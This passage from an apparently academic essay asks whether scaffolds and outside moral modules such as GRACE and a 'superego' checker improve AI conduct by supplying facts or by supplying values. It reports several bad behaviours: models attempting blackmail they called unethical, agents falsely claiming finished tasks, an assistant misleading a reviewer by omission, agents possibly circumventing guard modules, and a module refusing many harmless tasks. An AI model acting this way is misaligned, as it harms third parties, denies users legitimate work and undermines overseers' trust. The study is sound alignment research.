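The obvious objection to McDowell's account is that perception tells people how the world is, and only a desire can make them act on it. McDowell asks which desire is missing. A concern for friends doesn't explain why the friend's trouble stood out over everything else. The person's whole idea of how to live might explain it, but McDowell argues that nobody can write this idea down as a set of rules, because any set applied mechanically would sometimes give an answer that seems wrong. Understanding the idea requires understanding how the person sees particular cases, so it can't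 be a desire separate from perception. Cadilha (2019) argues in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons* that McDowell's account is unrealistic on both philosophical and empirical grounds.

If McDowell is right, the information reply relies on a separation between information and values that doesn't exist in good agents. A scaffold can insert the sentence "the client will read about Tom's diagnosis", but making the model see this as the fact that settles the matter would also change what the model values. McDowell does think a skilful description can sometimes bring people to see a case differently, and the scene descriptions that made Gemini far more likely to follow norms may have worked this way. But he thinks people learn to see new cases rightly from a few examples only because they share a human nature and a way of life. It is an open question whether a model trained on human writing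 shares enough of either.

The hardest case for his view is someone who understands the harm and doesn't care. Railton develops an example from Hume, a "sensible knave" who lies and steals whenever he gains by it. Railton's Knave agrees that his attitude is unjust and then asks, "But what is that to me?" He can tell truly just people from those who only seem so, and he uses this knowledge in his schemes. Railton concludes that a rational agent may have no reason to obey moral demands that apply to it.

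McDowell could reply that Knave doesn't see injustice as a virtuous person does. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone trying to reform Knave by informing him, because he would accept everything they could tell him. The models that called blackmail unethical and then attempted it looked much like Knave, although some may have been playing a role.

### Caring about what is right, whatever it turns out to be

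A distinction from Smith's earlier work is more promising for the information reply. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer, 1997) introduces it with the sentence "I want a sloop", which can mean that I want to own some sloop or other, or that there is a particular boat I want. The desire to do what is right is ambiguous in the same way. An agent can want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be (*de dicto*), or care directly about particular things that are in fact right, such as a friend's welfare (*de re*).

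How an agent responds to moral argument can depend on what it already wants. In Smith's example, a lifelong libertarian voter becomes convinced that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If the voter wanted to do whatever is right, the new belief is enough to explain the new motive. If the voter only wanted to support the libertarians, that desire could continue despite the new belief.

Smith thought that good people's concerns aren't rooted in the first kind of motive. A man who saves his wife instead of a stranger only because he believes it is right seems to care about the wrong thing, and Smith called this moral fetishism. Lillehammer disagrees. He describes a woman who is tired of her husband, indifferent to his feelings and meets someone charming at a party. Her standing desire to do what is right keeps her from having an affair when her affection for her husband can't. Bosco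 (2025) also questions whether the fetishism charge is as decisive as Smith believed. The charge matters less for an office assistant, because Tom needs it to be discreet more than he needs it to be fond of him.

An assistant with the first kind of motive takes the content of its values from its beliefs about what is right, so better information could correct it. Suppose that it gives harm to Tom a weight of only 0.1 and knows that the client is on the list. As before, it values sending the candid message at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Now suppose it also counts doing wrong as a loss of *m*, and that *p* is the probability it assigns to the message being wrong. Sending is then worth:

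```
0.6 − m · p
```

With *m* = 1 and *p* = 0.3, sending is worth 0.3, so the assistant sends. The scaffold then searches a collection of norms and finds one against sharing a colleague's diagnosis. If the collection contains such a warning for 90% of wrong actions and 10% of permissible ones, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, raises *p* to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. Sending is now worth about −0.19, so the assistant doesn't send. Its U and its weak concern for Tom are unchanged. This case is unusually favourable to the information reply, because a fact has made up for a badly flawed weight.

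It depends on two conditions. The first is that the assistant already wants strongly enough to do what is right. If *m* is below 0.6, sending has a positive value even when *p* = 1, so no norm can stop the assistant from sending. This is the same weight threshold as in the earlier examples, with concern for doing right in place of concern for Tom.

The second condition is that the source is reliable. If the collection had warnings against 50% of wrong actions and 40% of permissible ones, the same warning would raise *p* only to about 0.35, and the assistant would still send the message. It would do worse if it trusted a bad source, because it would follow the source's mistakes. NormBank would be a doubtful source because it describes what people expect, which isn't always right.

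An assistant that wants to do what is right, unlike the earlier one that simply penalised breaking rules, treats a rule as evidence of what is right. It should therefore give less weight to a rule from a poor source. An experimenter could test for this by showing a model the same rule with and without a note that the company had withdrawn it because it harmed people. The experiments on stated norms described earlier didn't make this comparison.

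### Knowing without caring

Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* considers whether an AI could get such a motive from intelligence alone. Bensinger was answering Richard Loosemore, who doubted that a highly intelligent AI told to maximise human pleasure would put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore argued that an AI which misunderstood the instruction so badly would be too stupid to be dangerous.

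Bensinger agrees that a superintelligent AI would understand what its makers meant. But the AI acts on the goal they gave it, and understanding their intentions doesn't make those intentions its goal. In an example from a comment in the forum debate *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, the AI listens to people's protests and realises that its programmers now see the goal as a mistake, but carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they had intended.

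One proposal is to tell the AI to work out what people really want and then do it, which would give it a motive like the desire to do whatever is right. Bensinger replies that programmers would first have to make the AI care about this instruction, while it was still too simple to understand it. They can't use the finished system's wisdom to design its starting point. If they found a way to make an AI care about their true intentions, they would already have solved the problem the instruction was meant to avoid.

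For the information reply, this means that retrieving more norms cannot create the disposition to follow them. A serious objection is that Bensinger had in mind a system whose programmers write its goal by hand before it understands anything. Language models learn to understand people's intentions from human writing, and developers then train them to act on those intentions without first needing a theory of what people value. Anthropic reduced blackmail by training models on conversations about ethical dilemmas, which would make little sense if the models couldn't understand the conversations. This weakens the argument that values must come before understanding, but knowing is still different from caring, since the models often knew that blackmail was wrong before this training.

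Nick Bostrom (2012) makes a more general claim in *The Superintelligent Will*, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Hume's view supports the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs can motivate. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also be so unlike a human that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, arguing that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad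 range of goals.

Critics object that if moral truths motivate everyone who grasps them, many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible. Bostrom answers that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability a full grasp of moral truths requires. An agent that has to predict people must understand a good deal about what they consider wrong, but Knave's case suggests that this understanding isn't enough to motivate it, since he predicts people using a concept of justice that doesn't move him. To show that Bostrom avoids their objection only by definition, the critics would have to show that successful planning requires a deeper grasp of morality than Knave has.

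Bostrom claims only that the combinations are possible, not that they are equally likely or equally easy to build. The thesis gives no reason to expect a model trained on human writing to be as indifferent to Tom as a machine that counts sand. But it does imply that a designer can't infer good values from a model's skill, and that a more capable model may need fewer facts from the scaffold without being any more willing to act on them.

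Bostrom also predicts that a capable agent would freely revise its subgoals in response to new information but would usually have a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. He allows exceptions, including an agent whose final goals concern its own character, such as becoming compassionate. Suppose Priya's assistant had that goal and the scaffold showed it a log of past messages in which it had disclosed too much about other people. It would have a reason to correct for giving their privacy too little weight, perhaps by asking Tom before it mentioned him at all. An assistant without that goal could learn only which disclosures people had noticed from the same log.

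## Which steps the model controls and what an outside module adds

Priya's assistant can learn from a log of past disclosures only if something shows it the log. A scaffold can do this automatically, but in many agents the wrapped model decides what to look up, whom to consider and how to describe what it finds. Flawed values can affect all these decisions before the model compares any outcomes.

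### Who decides at each step

A model that can retrieve evidence must first decide to look for it. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, asked four models whether to launch a system immediately or inspect safety evidence first, in settings such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. When a model inspected the evidence and found a problem that called for cancelling, it responded correctly 88% to 100% of the time. A scaffold that always fetched the evidence would therefore have helped o3 a good deal, which is consistent with the information reply.

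But the models' priorities influenced whether they inspected. o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the possible harm was negligible and in 89% when it was high, although the severity of the harm didn't change the points. In a smaller test, all four models always inspected when there was no charge, but a 60-point charge cut the rate to 72% for Opus and 18–33% for the others. Skipping an inspection isn't always a sign of bad values, since the charge can exceed the benefit of inspecting.

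The message example shows how a flawed weight on harm to Tom reduces the assistant's motive to search. At *w* = 0.5, the assistant values sending the candid message at 0.4 without a directory lookup and expects 0.7 with one, so the lookup is worth 0.3 to it. People would gain 0.9 from the lookup. If the assistant counts the time or effort of searching as a loss of 0.4, it won't search, even though the result would have made it behave well. At *w* = 0.1, the lookup is worth nothing to it, because it would send the message whatever it found.

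The model may also choose who counts as affected. A prompt that tells it to list stakeholders produces a longer list, but the model still picks the categories, and a category like "the invitees" includes the client without drawing attention to them. The model also limits what any scorer can choose when it proposes the actions. If all three drafts mention the hospital, even a scorer with perfect values can only reject them all or pick the least harmful one.

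The model's description of an outcome may be wrong. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that could send email and run commands on a computer. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A program that inspects the system can catch a false report like this, but a true report that leaves something out is much harder to catch.

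### An omission without a false statement

Suppose the invitation list has ten people on it, nine colleagues and the client. The assistant has *w* = 0.1, and the scaffold asks it to summarise the effects of the candid message for a reviewer that gives harm to Tom its full weight. The assistant writes, truthfully, that nine of Tom's colleagues will learn why the review is moving and can adjust their plans. After reading this, the reviewer lowers its probability that the list includes an outsider from 0.3 to 0.05. It values the message at 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8 and approves it. If the summary had mentioned the client, the reviewer would have valued the message at 1 − 4 = −3.

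Checking each sentence of the summary would reveal nothing wrong. The assistant could have left out the client without meaning to deceive anyone, because a model that cares little about Tom's privacy has little reason to think the client is worth mentioning.

A reviewer that knew the assistant's habits could treat its silence about outsiders as a warning. More simply, the scaffold could require the assistant to answer a fixed question, such as whether anyone on the list works for another company. The assistant would then have to reveal the client or write something false, which the directory would expose. This works only for questions the designer thought to ask, so having the reviewer read the list directly is better still.

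### Three ways to divide the work

Designers can let the wrapped model control every step of the loop, have an outside module supply the facts, or have outside modules both supply the facts and decide what is permitted. The table shows what controls each step in a typical version of each design.

| Step | Model runs the loop | Outside facts | Outside permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to look up | Wrapped model | Program or second model | Program or second model |
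| List the people affected | Wrapped model | Program or second model | Program or second model |
| Propose actions | Wrapped model | Wrapped model | Wrapped model, within limits |
| Describe the outcomes | Wrapped model | Program or second model | Program or second model |
| Score or veto | Wrapped model | Wrapped model | Outside module |

Some early proposals gave the model written principles but left it to apply them. The top layer of Shapiro and colleagues' Autonomous Cognitive Entity (ACE) framework monitors the five below it and contains a constitution with instructions to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. Language models interpret the constitution, and Shapiro and colleagues recommend using several together to guard against the biases of any one.

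Another early proposal, the "exemplary actor", has a very capable model draft a plan and then criticise it repeatedly, using a different approved textbook in its prompt each time, including one on ethics. The model revises the plan until no textbook yields a substantial criticism. The proposal assumes that the final plan will follow the textbooks, but the same model writes the criticisms and judges which are substantial, so a model that gives Tom's interests little weight could dismiss a point about his privacy as minor.

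The claim that a scaffold can improve conduct by supplying information, without changing the model's values, fits best when the outside module supplies facts. A company directory or a test run of the mail system gives the model information it didn't choose to seek, and the model still makes the decision. A second model can also supply such information if it knows more than the first, as some of the household-game experiments showed. But its own values affect what it chooses to mention, so it isn't a neutral source.

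### GRACE: a separate module for moral reasoning

GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment) is a detailed example of a design in which the agent needs permission from an outside module. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) object to agents in which one opaque process handles both the task and the ethics. Their design builds on *Acting for the Right Reasons*, in which Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) proposed a "moral shield" that limits an agent to actions consistent with the moral reasons it recognises.

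GRACE has three parts. The moral module looks for morally relevant facts and applies rules that link each kind of fact to a kind of action. When rules conflict, it uses set priorities to choose between them. It produces a list of permitted kinds of action, such as "protect this person's data". The decision module contains the original agent, which chooses the specific action that best serves its task within those limits. The guard checks that action against the list and can block it. A moral advisor, who might be a person or a committee, corrects the system when it gets a case wrong.

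Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant whose initial rules are to protect private data and follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the moral module requires the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects, and the module adds a rule that the assistant should report foreseeable harm even if this reveals private data.

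The patient's message contained the facts from the start. The assistant's conduct improved because the advisor supplied a missing priority, so the change in values was outside the wrapped model.

In a later message, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The module has no rule for ranking this wish against the duty to report, so it permits the agent to follow either one. The wrapped agent then decides based on its own values, as it does wherever the module's rules don't settle the choice.

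The guard also has to recognise what kind of action it is checking. Jahn and colleagues cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that one movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Sending the candid message both explains a schedule change and discloses a diagnosis. A guard that recognised only the explanation would let the message through, even if the moral module had a strict rule about health information.

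Jahn and colleagues report two prototypes, one for reinforcement learning agents and one for language models. They say the prototypes show that the approach is feasible and can guide behaviour, but they give no measurements. They plan to test how much the moral rules reduce task performance, how reliably agents follow the rules in new situations, and how well the system learns from real human advisors.

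*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes the work behind the reinforcement-learning prototype. A simulated agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge, where it might push people into the river or find someone drowning. A program with fixed rules acted as the moral judge and gave the agent feedback on individual cases. From this feedback, the agent learned duties not to push people and to rescue them, and it acted on those duties. The test showed that an agent can learn and follow duties someone else has chosen, but not that giving an agent facts improves its conduct.

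*Springdrift* (2026) describes another outside module. The operator writes the module's norms, and the agent can't change them while it runs. In the paper's worked example, a user asks the agent to send an unreviewed report to an outside client. The module compares the request with the operator's norms, finds that a legal norm about the operator's authority outranks it, and forbids the action. The wrapped model's attitude to the client doesn't affect this verdict.

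### The Superego agent: a chosen set of principles

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a "superego" module that checks an inner agent's plan against principles the user chooses. A user might select a vegan constitution or a company's code of ethics and set how strictly it applies, from 1 to 5. Before the agent acts, the module can allow the plan, block it, suggest a change or ask the user. A basic set of rules against serious harm, called the universal ethical floor, applies whatever the user selects.

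Watson and colleagues tested the module on two benchmarks. On a set of HarmBench prompts written to trick models into harmful answers, the module cut the prompts' success rate from 9.1% to 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.7% to 0.025% for GPT-4o. On AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, it raised the refusal rate from 52.6% to 99.4% for Gemini and from 72% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.

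At first the module also blocked many of AgentHarm's harmless tasks, raising refusals from about 5% to 75% for Gemini and from 2.3% to 52.3% for Claude. Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 of Claude's refusals after some initial changes and thought 11 were justified, for example because a request looked like gift-card fraud. After they reworded the ethical floor further, Claude refused only 2.27% of the harmless tasks and still refused 96.6% of the harmful ones. Gemini's last reported refusal rate on harmless tasks was about 50%. The researchers avoided rules aimed at particular test questions, but they made the changes after seeing how the module handled the benchmark, so it might refuse more harmless requests elsewhere.

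These results cover only the universal ethical floor. Watson and colleagues describe experiments on personal constitutions, such as whether the module would stop a shopping agent from buying nuts for someone with an allergy, but report no results from them. Both benchmarks also focus on harmful requests. Priya's request is harmless, and the danger to Tom comes from how the assistant fulfils it.

One failure shows that an outside module needs information too. A user asked the agent to check a doctor's email for people seeking illegitimate prescriptions and to confirm the paid ones by email. The module classified this as fraud prevention and allowed it. Watson and colleagues suspect that it lacked the information that the agent had a tool for sending email. If so, supplying that information might have improved the module's verdict, but the improvement would have depended on the module's values,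 not the inner agent's.

### Whose values produce the improvement

The assistant with *w* = 0.1 sends the candid message even when it has the information about the client. If a reviewer with full concern for Tom makes the decision instead and receives the lookup result directly, it blocks the message when an outsider is on the list and allows it otherwise. This raises the expected result for people from −0.2 to 0.7.

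The assistant's own concern for Tom played no part in this. The improvement required the reviewer's values as well as the fact, so it is no evidence that the assistant's values were good enough once the assistant knew the fact. The same is true whenever an outside module scores or vetoes actions. Such a design may work very well, but its success doesn't support the information reply.

A defender of scaffolds can correctly reply that the module is part of the scaffold and the agent as a whole behaves better with it, so the scaffold has added alignment. It makes no difference to Tom which component protects him. This reply also partly answers the objection that the module itself would have to be aligned, because a rule against telling outsiders about a colleague's diagnosis is much easier to write than a complete account of good values. Someone who can't make a model care about privacy may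 still be able to write that rule.

But this defence replaces the original claim with one that needs different evidence. A designer who relies on information has to show that the wrapped model acts well once it has the facts, while one who relies on a module has to show that its principles are good, that it receives the relevant facts and that harmful actions can't bypass it. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their module leaves the inner agent's goals unchanged and that a sufficiently capable agent might learn to get around it, which a model that would have protected Tom anyway has no reason to do.

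The distinction also matters when someone removes the module or uses the model elsewhere. In a new scaffold, an assistant with *w* = 0.5 needs only the directory to handle the message well, while one with *w* = 0.1 needs another reviewer.

### An experiment that would separate the two

An experimenter could separate the effects by giving the same information to several models with known, different values, with and without outside scoring. The table shows the predictions for the message example. Each figure is the expected result for people, and the outside scorer counts harm to Tom at full weight.

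| Model's weight on the harm | Own scoring, no lookup | Own scoring, lookup | Outside scoring, no lookup | Outside scoring, lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The columns in which the model does its own scoring test the information reply. With outside scoring, the lookup raises the result by 0.7 for every model, including the model that would ignore the fact if it made the decision itself. An experimenter who tested only agents with an outside scorer could easily credit this gain to the wrapped models.

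To vary values without varying ability, the experimenter could train copies of one open model to accept different amounts of harm to third parties. The experimenter would then give each copy separate choices, with every relevant fact stated beside each option, to measure how much weight it actually gives that harm. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing moral reasoning in AI, similarly recommends evaluating a system's values separately from its ability to apply norms. In the main test, a fixed program would give each copy the same plain facts, with no rules or requests. The outside scorer would read those facts directly, so a copy couldn't influence the scorer by omitting any. The tests of binding checks showed that the experimenter would also have to count completed work.

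*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the part of this experiment without outside scoring. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the prompt named it and listed how much fuel each option would use. Driving over the animal used no extra fuel, while swerving around it usually used 2 units from a supply of about 200. The tractors had enough fuel to harvest the whole field without killing anything.

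All the models had the same facts about the animal and the price, but GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. Missing information can't explain a difference this large. Hitting rocks damaged the tractor, and every model avoided almost all of them, so they understood the controls. GPT-5.6 Terra also brought in the most corn, so sparing the animals did little to reduce its harvest.

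These rates come from a version of the prompt that listed morality among the crew's scoring criteria, without defining it or mentioning animals. With this prompt, five of the six models that reasoned before answering killed under 6% of the animals. When Brazilek and colleagues removed the references to morality, all six killed more than 84%. The models evidently knew that sparing an animal was the moral choice, but most acted on this only when told that morality would be scored. The mention of morality added no information about the animals, so it worked more like an instruction than a fact.

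Adding accurate information could also make the models less careful. When the prompt with the morality criterion included four points about how the tractor worked, Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the prompt's length wasn't the cause. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the operating details may have changed the role the models adopted.

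HarvestBench doesn't include an outside scorer or a condition that hides the facts, and its nine models differ in ability as well as values. Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared optional advice with binding checks in four models, varying who had the final say, but the same model normally ran both the agent and the check. HarvestBench could come closer to the full experiment by adding a condition that describes each animal only as an obstacle, to show the effect of naming it. It could also let a separate program decide whether the tractor swerves, based on a fixed limit on the fuel used to save each animal's life.
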